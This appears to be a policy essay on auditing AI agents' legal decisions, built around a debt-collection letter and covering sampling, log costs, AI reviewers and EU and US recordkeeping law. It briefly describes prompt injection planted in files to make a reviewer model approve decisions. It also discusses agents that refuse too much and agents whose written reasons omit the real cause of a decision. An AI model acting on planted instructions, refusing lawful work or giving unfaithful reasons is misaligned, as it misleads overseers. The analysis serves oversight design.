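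Kleven and colleagues find that Becker's model can explain their results if the chance of detection differs by type of income. A taxpayer who hides wages contradicts a document the tax authority already holds, and a computer can find the mismatch without an audit. The low overall audit rate is therefore a poor measure of the risk of being caught.

A deployer's agent log resembles self-reported income because the firm keeps the log and suffers if it contains a violation. The log becomes more like a Danish wage slip when someone else holds matching information. In the debt example, the consumer's bank knows when she paid the $50, the mailing company has a copy of the letter, and the developer may have a record of what the model received and produced. A regulator that obtained these records could search by computer for letters that threaten a lawsuit long after the last payment.

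Matching a firm's records against outside records works for facts. It would catch a firm that changed the payment date, but it could not settle whether New Mexico's revival rule applied to a car loan. No third party can report the right answer to a legal question the way an employer can report a wage. Outside records can still confirm what the agent knew when it decided, so the reviewer has only the legal question left to judge.

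### When the violator is software

NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US Justice Department summary of Nagin's work, describes deterrence as a theory of choice in which people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of crime. An AI agent may never weigh these on its own behalf. By default, it also lacks a human employee's fear of prison or disgrace, as the Lawfare report on the Cambridge workshop points out.

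A deployer could tell the agent that inspectors will read its files. This might change the agent's behaviour, since language models respond to many kinds of statements in their instructions. But the deployer would have to measure the effect and could remove the statement at any time, so a dependable threat has to target the people who can change the agent.

Those people work for different companies. The deployer writes the instructions, chooses which databases the agent can search and decides when it must ask a person. The developer trains the model. If the agent threatened to sue because the firm had told it to treat every payment as a revival, the firm is the right company to fine. If the model tends to stop at the first statute it finds, the firm can add a check or buy another model, but only the developer can retrain it. A fine on the firm then works only to the extent that the firm can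 press the developer to fix the model, and a small customer may be unable to do that. Lawfare adds that it could be unjust to hold the principal fully responsible when an agent uses criminal means to carry out an innocent order.

A fined deployer may also overreact and have the agent refuse every doubtful letter. The regulator would see violations fall and might count this as success.

Inspection has one large advantage when the agents are software. In Becker's model, detection prevents later violations only through punishment and the fear of it. But when an inspector finds a mistake in an AI agent's reasoning, the developer or deployer can correct it in every copy, including copies whose files nobody has read. A firm with human clerks would have to retrain each one, and the retraining might not work.

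The value of this depends on how soon inspectors find the mistake. Suppose an agent repeats the same error, and inspectors read a random 1% of its files as it works and recognise the error half the time. On average, the agent will have made the error 200 times by the first detection, or 2,000 times if inspectors read only 0.1% of the files. The firm can then stop the error and trace the earlier letters. Frequent small inspections therefore do more good than one large inspection at the end of the year, even if inspectors read the same number of files.

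A correction that stops one mistake may cause another, and a reviewer who misreads the law can make every copy of the agent wrong at once. Before relying on a correction, the firm should rerun old files through the corrected agent, including files that the agent had handled properly.

### How many files an inspector must read

If a share *e* of all decisions is wrong and an inspector reads *n* files at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong decision is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. If 1% of decisions are wrong and the inspector reads 300 files, the chance that all 300 are sound is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong decision. Dividing three by the error rate gives roughly the number of files needed for a 95% chance.

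| Share of decisions that are wrong | Files needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |

The total number of decisions hardly affects these figures as long as it is much larger than the sample. An inspector who reads three hundred files learns about as much about ten million decisions as about a hundred thousand. Large deployments therefore require less reading per decision.

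The arithmetic assumes that the inspector recognises every error. An inspector who misses half of them needs twice as many files. A sample large enough to probably catch one error can also be too small to measure the error rate precisely. If three of the 300 files are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. If none is wrong, the rate could still be close to 1%, or almost 10,000 wrong decisions in a million.

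Whether this deters the firm depends on how the regulator sets the sanction. Suppose that 1% of the firm's million letters are unlawful and each brings in $100, for a total of $1 million. An inspector who reads 300 files has a 0.03% chance of reading any particular letter, so a fine for each unlawful letter found would have to exceed about $333,000 to make the practice unprofitable. But the inspector has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10,000 unlawful letters. If finding one leads to a sanction for the whole practice, a sanction above about $1.05 million is enough.

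US Medicare already does something like the second. When a doctor or hospital has a high rate of billing errors, Medicare's contractors can review a sample of claims, estimate the total overpayment across all claims and demand it back. They commonly claim an amount near the low end of the estimate, which protects the provider from an unlucky sample. With AI agents, the regulator could often count the similar cases instead of estimating them.

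None of this works against a single very profitable violation. If one decision in a million is an unlawful payment of $50 million, a random sample of 300 has a 0.03% chance of including it. Auditors have long addressed this problem with monetary unit sampling, which gives each dollar the same chance of selection, so a $50 million payment is 50,000 times as likely to be selected as a $1,000 one.

### Choosing close calls and refusals

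Most of an agent's errors of legal judgment will fall in a small part of its work. An inspector can read more files from that part and still estimate the overall error rate, by measuring each part's error rate separately and weighting it by that part's share of all decisions. The table below illustrates the effect for a hypothetical million decisions, using invented error rates.

| Group | Decisions | Assumed share wrong | Wrong decisions | Files in a random sample of 1,000 | Files in a weighted sample of 1,000 |
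|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 970,000 | 0.01% | 97 | 970 | 300 |
| Close calls where the agent acted | 20,000 | 4% | 800 | 20 | 400 |
| Refusals | 10,000 | 3% | 300 | 10 | 300 |

The random sample would contain about one wrong decision on average, compared with about 25 in the weighted sample for the same amount of reading. To estimate the total, the inspector scales up the error count in each group. For example, if 16 of 400 sampled close calls are wrong, the inspector estimates about 800 errors among all 20,000.

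The agent alone should not decide which decisions are close calls. An agent that read only New Mexico's revival provision would have marked the letter as routine. A better test could use facts in the file, so that the firm or the regulator treats every threat to sue as a close call if the last regular payment is older than the state's limitation period. They could also do so if a second AI model reaches a different answer. The random sample of routine files helps catch errors that these tests miss. A sample of 300 files would probably include at least one error if the error rate were 1%, but the chance is only about 3% at the 0.01% rate assumed in the table.

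Refusals need their own group because few people outside the firm would hear of them. A consumer who receives an unlawful letter may complain, but when an agent wrongly declines to send a lawful letter, only the creditor loses, and it may not know that the agent was wrong. An inspector who reads only the letters that were sent will also push the developer towards an agent that refuses too much.

Some bad refusals look fine when reviewed one at a time. Lawfare describes an agent that has learned from its training data that men commit more violent crime than women, and that refuses a man's request it would grant to a woman. Each refusal might come with a plausible reason, so an inspector would have to compare refusal rates across many similar requests, or rerun the same request with only the person's sex changed.

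The firm should not know in advance which files inspectors will read, as the leaked PCAOB lists at KPMG showed. But it can safely know the general rule, such as that inspectors will read one close call in fifty. If inspectors always recognise and punish the violations they read, then by Becker's arithmetic a 2% chance of being read means that deterring a violation worth $1,000 to the firm takes a sanction above $50,000. A routine decision in the same scheme has about a 0.03% chance of being read, so the sanction would have to exceed $3 million. A dishonest firm therefore gains a great deal if it can get its close calls classed as routine.

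### What a million decisions cost to keep and read

If each file takes ten megabytes, mostly scanned contracts and copies of web pages, and cloud storage costs $25 per terabyte per month, then a million files take ten terabytes and cost $250 a month to store. In a rough budget, the main expense is people's time.

| Task | Assumptions | Cost for a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Store every file for seven years | 10 megabytes each, one copy | $21,000 |
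| A lawyer reads 1,000 files | 30 minutes each at $150 an hour | $75,000 |
| An AI model reads every file | 20 cents each | $200,000 |
| A lawyer reads every file | 30 minutes each at $150 an hour | $75 million |

The 20 cents covers reading 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at $3 per million, plus writing a short finding. Model prices vary widely, so the actual figure could easily be several times higher or lower. The lawyers would need 500,000 hours, a year's work for nearly 280 of them. Even if an agent's files were ten times as large and the firm kept three copies, storage would cost $630,000, less than 1% of the cost of having lawyers read everything.

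The US stock market keeps records on a far larger scale. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, regulators took months to reconstruct it. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, which records every order, change, cancellation and trade in US shares and listed options. It takes in hundreds of billions of records on a busy day. Its 2025 budget was about $249 million. If it averages 300 billion records on each of 250 trading days, it costs about $3.30 per million records, including the computing needed to link each order to its later trades.

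At that rate, a million agent decisions with 100 logged events each would cost about $330. This understates the cost of the agents' files, because a stock order fits into a few standard fields, while a legal judgment comes with contracts, emails and statutes. The audit trail also cost much more than planned. When the SEC approved the design in 2016, the exchanges expected it to cost between $36.5 million and $55 million a year to run. The SEC expected the whole industry to spend about $1.7 billion a year, mostly because brokers would have to produce records in the required form.

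A central register of AI agents' decisions could have the same outcome. It would be cheaper for each firm to keep its own files in a common format and hand over the ones a regulator selects, though the regulator would then depend on the firm to hand over all of them.

### AI reviewers

An AI model could read every file at 20 cents each and pass the doubtful ones to a lawyer. Suppose it reads the million decisions in the weighted-sampling example, of which about 1,200 are wrong. If it flags 70% of the wrong decisions and 2% of the sound ones, the lawyer receives 840 wrong decisions and about 20,000 sound ones, so 96% of the flags are false alarms. Having a lawyer read all the flagged files at $75 each would cost about $1.56 million, nearly eight times as much as the AI reading.

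The total comes to roughly $2,100 for each wrong decision found, compared with $3,000 for the weighted sample. The machine's larger advantage is that it finds 840 errors instead of 25. That matters if the firm wants to correct individual letters, and it also means a much smaller sanction can deter violations. At a 70% chance of detection, a violation worth $1,000 needs a sanction of only about $1,430.

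These figures assume that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the agent's. If both models learned from the same legal texts and overlook the section that gives other New Mexico statutes priority, the reviewer will approve the letters that are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on standard tests. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

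Those were mostly multiple-choice questions, and reading a file is a different task. But the result makes it unsafe to assume that a reviewer from another company is independent. If an agent errs in 1% of cases and an independent reviewer misses a tenth of the errors, errors get through in 0.1% of cases. If the reviewer shares the agent's blind spots and misses four-fifths of them, that rises to 0.8%.

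A reviewer that sees the agent's statement of reasons first may accept it too readily. It would be better to give the reviewer the facts and legal sources without the agent's conclusion, let it decide, and then compare its answer with the agent's. A lawyer would read the file if the answers differ. The reviewer should also treat text in the file as evidence rather than instructions, because a dishonest deployer could plant a sentence telling it to approve the decision. Developers have not found a reliable defence against this trick, called prompt injection.

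Lawyers can measure how much the reviewer misses by mixing in files with known faults. If it catches 180 out of 200, its miss rate for faults of that kind is about 10%, and probably between 6% and 15%. But this tests only for faults that somebody already knew how to look for. To find mistakes that both models missed and no tester thought of, a lawyer has to read a random sample of the files the reviewer approved. If she reads 300, she would probably catch a mistake of this sort that affects 1% of approved files. Rarer ones will most likely come to light through a consumer's lawsuit.

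### Should anyone inspect everything?

Cheap AI reviewers would let a regulator examine every decision, which some scholars think would be a mistake. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015), Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues argue that legislators write many laws on the assumption that officials will overlook small breaches. A speed limit with a heavy fine is tolerable because police stop few drivers and let some of those off. If a machine penalized every breach, the law would in effect become harsher, though nobody had voted to change it. They want governments to deliberately preserve some inefficiency in enforcement.

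The Lawfare report notes that people often resent complete enforcement even of laws they support, and cites a speed camera that Zurich scrapped after it had issued millions in fines. It also refers to European privacy law, where automated monitoring could give force to rules that officials rarely enforce. This has already happened once on a small scale. In 2022 a Munich court awarded €100 to a website visitor because the site had passed the visitor's internet address to Google by loading a font from Google's servers. Others then used software to find websites that did the same and sent their owners bulk demands for payment.

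Automation can also hide a choice about what counts as one violation. In an experiment by Lisa Shay, Hartzog and others, 52 programmers each wrote software to issue speeding tickets from the same record of an hour-long drive. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. An AI reviewing debt letters would have to make similar choices, such as whether to count three reminders about one debt as one violation or three.

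In *The Right to Break the Law?*, Bart Custers (2023) argues that perfect enforcement stops law from developing. People sometimes show that a law is outdated or unjust by breaking it, and courts and legislators respond. If nobody can break a law, it may go unchallenged for much longer.

The New Mexico dispute is a mild example of his point. The state's Supreme Court ruled on part payments because Autovest had acted on a contested reading and the buyers challenged it. The court might never have heard the case if every collector's agent had refused to act on that reading, or if inspectors had penalised every letter that relied on it.

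Parts of this objection have good answers. A regulator could read every file and still be lenient, requiring the firm to correct small errors and keeping fines for serious or deliberate ones. Officials would then know the facts when deciding whether to be lenient. Combining rare inspections with very large penalties is also unfair, because two firms that behave identically can be punished very differently. As the chance of detection rises, the sanction must fall, because a $100,000 fine designed for a 1% chance of detection is absurd for a $1,000 violation once detection is nearly certain.

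Custers's concern is also weaker for a company that uses an agent for profit than for a citizen who breaks a law on principle. A firm that thinks a rule is wrong can have a person make the decision openly and defend it in court, while a breach that nobody discovers does not help courts reform the law.

The privacy side of the objection is harder to answer. When a citizen's own agent files her taxes, argues with her landlord and books her medical appointments, a regulator that reads every decision the agent makes is also watching her. Even if officials promise leniency today, their successors could use the files to punish old breaches that nobody had previously cared about.

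It makes sense, then, to vary inspection with the kind of deployer and the potential harm. A large debt collector has a weak claim to be left alone, because one misreading by its agent can frighten thousands of people. An AI reviewer could reasonably read all of the collector's letters that threaten a lawsuit. For minor rules and personal agents, inspecting a small random sample would preserve most of the leniency that Hartzog and colleagues value.

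## What a reviewable record must contain, and what the law already requires

A lawyer who reads one of the debt collector's files wants to know what the agent did, what information it had, and why it chose as it did. Ordinary software already logs most of what an agent does, but it seldom keeps everything the agent read, and it records the agent's reasons only if someone designed the agent to write them down.

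### Events, inputs and reasons

Suppose no appeals court had decided whether a $50 payment could restart the limitation period when the agent sent the letter threatening to sue over the New Mexico car loan. The event log shows that the firm's instruction arrived at 9:14, that the agent searched a legal database, and that the letter went out a minute or two later. The lawyer can use the log to establish that the firm threatened to sue, when it did so, and whether an employee approved. Without the log, the firm could claim that a person wrote the letter or that nobody sent it.

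Sometimes a record of events is nearly enough. Regulation F penalises even honest mistakes, so if a New York credit card debt became time-barred before the consumer paid, a copy of the letter and the payment dates would prove the breach. The agent's reasons might at most affect the penalty.

The car loan is harder, and the lawyer also needs the inputs: the firm's standing instructions, the contract and payment history, the text of each statute the agent retrieved, and the model's version and settings. They help her work out whether a mistake came from the facts the creditor supplied, the firm's instructions or the model itself, since the event log could look the same in all three cases.

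Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe a failure in agents that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The agents kept demanding extra verification from customers who no longer needed it, because an outdated policy had stayed in the document store they searched. Security testing missed the problem, but an internal audit found it. A log entry reading "policy retrieved" would have looked normal, so a reviewer needed to know which version of the policy the agent had retrieved to see the fault.

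Reasons cover the options the agent rejected, how confident it was, and whether it asked a person and, if not, why. Suppose the log shows that the agent opened the section giving other New Mexico statutes priority over the revival rule. The agent might have misread that section, found it irrelevant, or recognised the conflict and taken the risk. The first two call for better legal reasoning, and the last calls for a limit on how much risk the agent may take. Without reasons, the lawyer can still work out whether the letter was lawful, but she can't tell whether a correct answer was luck. A written reason may be false, but she can check it against the log.

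The file should also include any threshold the firm set. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of a payment that a model scores at 0.72 for fraud risk, when the firm reviews only payments scored 0.75 or higher. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, either the score was too low or the threshold was too high, and an investigator needs both numbers to ask which. The same question arises for an agent that consults a lawyer only when its confidence falls below a set level.

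### A file for the debt letter

The invented file below is for a letter that the agent sent without asking anyone.

| Part of the file | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Case 20417; the collection firm as principal; the employee who gave the instruction; the agent's software version; the exact model version and settings |
| Instructions | The firm's standing instructions in full, and the task: send a letter threatening to sue for the balance |
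| Facts | The signed contract for a car bought on credit; last regular payment seven years ago; $50 received six months ago, with the bank's reference; the consumer's address in New Mexico |
| Legal sources | Full text, as retrieved, of the revival section, the section giving other statutes priority and the commercial code's four-year limit; the search terms used; no appeals court ruling found |
| Events | 09:14:02 instruction received; 09:14:09 account opened; 09:14:31 first search; 09:14:50 three sections opened; 09:15:22 decision and reasons recorded; 09:15:40 letter sent, copy attached |
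| Options rejected | Ask for payment without mentioning a lawsuit; refuse; ask the firm's lawyer |
| Reasons | The revival section covers any partial payment. The commercial code sets a time limit but does not say that a payment cannot restart it. The priority section may point the other way, but the two rules can operate together. |
| Confidence | 85% that the firm can still sue; the firm requires a lawyer's approval below 80% |
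| Person asked | None, because confidence was above the threshold |
| Aftermath | The consumer complained 12 days later; the firm withdrew the letter |

A collections lawyer with no connection to the case could follow this record, which is the test AS 1215 sets for audit files. She would see that the agent kept researching after it found the first helpful statute. She would probably object to the agent's 85% confidence, which is hard to justify when two statutes conflict and no court has ruled. The firm could then require a lawyer's approval whenever the agent finds such a conflict, however confident the agent is.

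The times also matter because they show that the agent recorded its reasons 18 seconds before the letter went out, so it did not compose them in response to the complaint.

If the agent had refused, the file would need the same facts and sources, plus the size of the debt and the date on which the firm would lose its claim if the payment did restart the period. These show what the firm could lose from a wrong refusal. The file should also record what the agent told the firm and what the firm did next, because a firm that dislikes a refusal can reword the instruction until the agent complies, or give the task to a different agent. A reviewer who sees only the final letter would miss this, so the software has to link every attempt to the same account.

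Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, propose something similar for actions that a company's own controls block. In their design, the software logs each denial as a separate event, and a checker confirms that no later step in the same chain changed anything. They designed this for a gateway that blocks an agent's actions, such as placing a stock order, but the same kind of entry would work for an agent that declines by itself.

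Not every decision needs so much detail. Solozobov's record format has light, sampled and full versions, and the firm could cut the statement of reasons to a line for routine letters. Cutting the record of inputs would be unwise, because the firm may learn only later that a letter it treated as routine was a close call, and by then the account data may have changed.

### Why rerunning the agent is not enough

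A firm might hope to avoid most of this recordkeeping by keeping only the instruction and the account number. If an inspector asked about a letter, the firm could run the agent again and watch what it did.

The agent may not do the same thing twice. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and turning the randomness down to zero doesn't remove all the variation. In September 2025, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, put the same question to one openly available model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects how the server rounds its arithmetic. A tiny difference can change the model's next word, after which the texts diverge. The researchers rewrote the software and got 1,000 identical answers, though more slowly. A debt collector that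 rents a model over the internet can't make that change itself. Different wording often leaves the decision unchanged, but it may change the decision in a close case.

The model may also be unavailable by the time someone reviews its decision. OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 to software developers in February 2025 and withdrew it that July. Consumers have a year to sue under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, so a firm that used GPT-4.5 to write collection letters could have been sued over one after losing access to the model.

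The outside world also changes. An agent that reran the New Mexico case today would find the state Supreme Court's 2024 decision and refuse to send the letter. Its refusal would not show whether sending the letter was reasonable before that decision.

A firm can avoid some of these problems by saving what the agent received. Rhodes and Kang's list of what a faithful replay needs includes the model version, the policies in force, the agent's memory, its tool definitions, any random seeds and the responses from outside sources. During the replay, the agent reads the saved responses instead of searching again. If one is missing, the replay fails. In their prototype, a typical record of eight events took up about 1.1 kilobytes after compression, most of it these captured inputs. A file with contracts and statutes would be thousands of times larger, though still cheap to store. But the list closely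 resembles the inputs in the model file above, so a firm that uses replay still has to keep them.

Even a perfect replay shows only that the same model gives the same output from the same inputs. If the model misread the revival section, the replay would repeat the misreading. Solozobov distinguishes replaying a decision from judging it, which means asking whether the agent had the right data and whether the model was fit for the task.

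Reruns are still useful as experiments. Suppose the firm runs the saved case 100 times. If the agent sends the letter 97 times, the decision reflects a stable tendency. If it sends the letter 55 times, the answer was close to a coin toss and the case should have gone to a lawyer. The firm could also remove the instruction to threaten a lawsuit, ask only whether the debt is enforceable, and see whether the agent reads the statutes differently. These tests show how the agent usually behaves, but they can't establish what led to the letter the consumer received.

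### When several agents share a decision

So far the example has had one agent and one log, but many companies now split such work among several agents. At the debt firm, one agent might fetch the payment history, another might research the law, and a coordinating agent, often called an orchestrator, might decide what to send. The research agent might belong to a legal database company.

Suppose the research agent finds all three New Mexico sections but replies only that a partial payment restarts the period. The coordinating agent accepts this and sends the letter. The firm's own log is accurate and complete, but it doesn't mention the section that gives other statutes priority. Only the database company's log could show that the research agent found that section and left it out. If that company deletes its logs after 30 days, anyone who reviews the letter later can't find this out.

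Solozobov names three ways records break down when agents divide up the work. In decision diffusion, no single step contains the decision. In evidence fragmentation, the pieces of evidence lie in different systems, often at different companies. In responsibility ambiguity, nobody can say which person or company answers for the result. His record format has six parts: a decision's context, its logic, its links to other systems, signs of its quality, any human override, and its timing. He judges that software that follows fixed rules fills in five of the six by its nature, while a system of AI agents fills in none. This is one researcher's analysis, based on his own format and not tested on working systems. It is a reason to design recordkeeping into such systems, but it doesn't show that adequate records are impossible.

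Guda and colleagues ran into this problem in practice. Their agents' tool calls produced logs, but auditors could not connect the entries to the customer decisions they had influenced. Without extra work, none of the agent software they used recorded each decision well enough to explain a refusal of credit. They had to record the messages between agents, where one agent's findings become another's facts, and attach a single case number to every step. They are consultants reporting on their own project, so their account is good evidence that the problem occurs but weaker evidence that their solution works elsewhere.

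Someone has to take charge of the combined record, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) assign the job to whoever operates the orchestration layer. Their guidance is part of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of AI safety research priorities with a companion report on managing agents. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Consensus. In the example, the operator would be the debt firm. This seems right because the firm chose the database company and can negotiate the contract. It could require the company to return the research agent's searches and sources with every answer, so it would not have to ask for them a year later.

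### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is the best-known law on AI logs. It requires logs only for "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mostly on what a system is for.

The main rule, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, is that a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs must capture events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system is sold, and help the deployer monitor its operation.

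Two further articles cover who must keep the logs. *Article 19*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial online edition of the Act, applies to the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets a matching rule for deployers. Both must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep them with the documents that financial services law already requires.

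The phrase "under its control" leaves a gap when companies divide the work. If the database company's research agent is not itself high-risk and neither the provider nor the debt collector controls its logs, these articles do not require anyone to keep them. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. That agreement could cover logs, but the Act does not expressly require this.

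Article 12 also prescribes no log format and, for most systems, no particular fields, as Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must show at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. Article 12 has no similar list for systems that decide about credit or benefits.

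Above all, these articles do not mention reasons, rejected options, the agent's confidence or the legal sources it read. A regulator could argue that Article 12's general aim of "traceability" requires some of this for an agent that makes legal judgments, but a provider could reply that the article refers only to events. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some significant decisions that rely on high-risk systems. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A deployer without records would struggle to give this explanation, but the article doesn't specify what to record when the decision is made.

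Many legal judgment calls would fall outside the Act's logging rules. *Annex I*, a guide to high-risk systems by the civil liberties group Statewatch, reproduces part of the Act's list. The list includes systems that evaluate creditworthiness and systems that help authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits, but it does not include debt collection letters. It also covers AI that helps a court research and apply the law, but not AI that helps a company decide whether its own conduct is legal.

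A collector's agent might still come under the rules because of another of its functions. The law firm William Fry reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, a system with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if one of its intended functions is. An agent sold for both credit checks and debt letters would then need logs for the letters too. A vendor could avoid this by excluding credit checks from the product's stated purpose. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*.

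Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act does not define an agent. It regulates AI systems, and a customer service agent becomes high-risk only in certain uses, such as when a company connects it to credit or insurance decisions. When an agent uses another company's general-purpose model, the model's provider and the agent's provider have separate duties. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

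### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The logging rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, changed the dates. Many guides still give the old date. Help Net Security gave it in spring 2026, when it was still correct, and noted that a delay was under negotiation.

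Articles 12, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. According to the regulation, the postponement is due to late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up national authorities.

If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Agents change often, so many will lose this exemption quickly, but providers and regulators may well disagree about whether a new underlying model is a significant change.

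The same regulation gives the AI Office stronger powers over some agents, mainly those whose provider built the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. The office can order these providers to explain their systems and keep any data and documents needed to check compliance. National authorities supervise most other deployers, so they would normally oversee a debt collector that buys an agent from an unrelated company.

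The AI Office has five years from an infringement to use these enforcement powers, but the minimum retention period for logs is only six months. An order to retain data can't recover what a company has already deleted. A regulator could say that a credit agent's purpose requires keeping logs longer than the minimum, but a cautious deployer would already be doing so.

Technical standards may eventually fill in what Article 12 leaves open. In April 2026, the European standards bodies were still drafting prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and prEN ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging. Nannini and colleagues report that the bodies aimed to complete the Act's main standards in the last quarter of 2026. Working drafts such as prEN 18229-1 were still confidential, so outsiders could not check whether they required reasons. The Future Society, a policy group whose report Nannini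 and colleagues cite, expected the standards not to address the risks from agents adequately.

### Reasons and records in US law

American law comes closest to requiring reasons when a lender refuses credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, the CFPB's Regulation B, the lender must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender cannot merely say that she failed its internal standards or scored too low.

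In a 2023 circular, the CFPB warned lenders using AI that they could not tick a reason on the sample form if it did not reflect the real one. It withdrew the circular in May 2025. Guda and colleagues point out that the duty to give the real reason comes from Regulation B, and that the CFPB's 2026 amendments left it unchanged, so lenders must still comply with it.

Regulation B also has a recordkeeping rule that covers more of the model file than the AI Act does. For 25 months after notifying a consumer credit applicant, the lender must generally keep the application, the recorded information used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons. These records include most of the inputs as well as the outcome.

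But the reasons it requires need little detail. The official commentary does not make the lender explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" can suffice. The reasons also don't explain legal judgments. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that the law lets it ignore an applicant's housing benefit, and refuses the loan. The notice might accurately give "insufficient income" as the reason, but an inspector would not learn from it how the agent made the legal error of excluding the benefit.

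Debt collectors have no similar duty to give reasons when they threaten to sue. Section 1006.100 of Regulation F requires them to keep records that are evidence of compliance or noncompliance until three years after their last collection activity on the debt. They must keep any recordings of phone calls for three years after the call. The rule clearly covers the New Mexico letter and the payment history. It probably also covers an agent's log and statement of reasons, if they exist, since they could show whether the firm complied. But the rule doesn't require the firm to have the agent write reasons, so a firm that fears what they might reveal can choose an agent that writes none.

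SEC Rule 17a-4 requires stockbrokers to preserve their business communications, including internal ones, for at least three years, and other records, such as ledgers, for six. Rule 4511 of FINRA, the industry body that supervises brokers, sets a six-year default for records that FINRA requires when no other rule gives a period. An AI agent's email to a customer is plainly a communication. A regulator might argue that messages between two of a firm's AI agents are equivalent to internal memos, but the rules were written for human staff and do not settle this.

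FINRA's 2026 oversight report, released on 9 December 2025, was the first of its annual reports to discuss supervision and recordkeeping for AI agents that carry out several steps on their own, according to Rhodes and Kang. FINRA warns that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace, and suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions. The report creates no new legal duties, but a broker that ignored it might have to explain why at its next examination.

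By contrast, bank regulators' main guidance on managing model risk, which includes documenting models, does not currently cover generative or agentic AI. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies revised the guidance in April 2026, and Guda and colleagues report that it expressly excludes these systems as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to rely on their general risk management.

### Guidance that asks for reasoning

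The Singapore Consensus recommends recording much more than any of these laws requires. Bengio and colleagues advise companies that build agents to log inputs, tool calls, outputs and "reasoning traces", the text a model produces while working towards an answer. The traces should show how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. For the debt letter, this would cover most of the model file, including the rejected option of asking a lawyer. Bengio and colleagues also say that the people an agent works for should be able to inspect what it did on their behalf.

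The guidance from Bengio and colleagues is not binding, and it somewhat overstates how far regulators already agree. It describes a shared expectation that logs will be automatic, protected against tampering and complete enough to reconstruct a system's chain of decisions. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which the guidance cites, requires automatic logs but mentions neither protection against tampering nor reasoning. A provider that read only the guidance would probably keep more records than the Act requires. The extra records would do a reviewer no harm, but a regulator could not fine a company for failing to keep them.

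Deployers may also be unable to follow the advice fully. OpenAI and Anthropic have generally given customers a summary of their newer reasoning models' traces rather than the full text. The debt firm can log only what it receives, so if the summary leaves out a sentence in which the model dismissed the four-year limit, a reviewer would have to ask the developer whether it still has the original.

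## Whether an agent's recorded reasons are its real reasons

Suppose the firm does receive the full trace and keeps it in the file for the New Mexico letter, and that the account the agent opened contained a note from the collections manager, who wanted the letter out before the end of the quarter. In its statement of reasons, the agent doesn't mention her. It cites the revival section and concludes that the two rules can operate together, which is close to Autovest's argument in court. If the agent would have refused or asked a lawyer without the note, then the manager's wish determined its decision and the file gives the wrong explanation.

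### Faithful, sound and persuasive reasons

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason matches what produced the decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes explanations that omit something that influenced the decision from those that cite something that did not. The debt statement has the first fault because it omits the manager. It also has the second if the agent would have sent the letter without finding the revival section.

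Legal soundness is separate from faithfulness. A reason is sound if the law supports it, whatever led the agent to write it down. Before 2024, the revival argument was defensible even if the agent added it for show. "I sent the letter because the manager wanted it" might be faithful, but it would not legally justify sending the letter.

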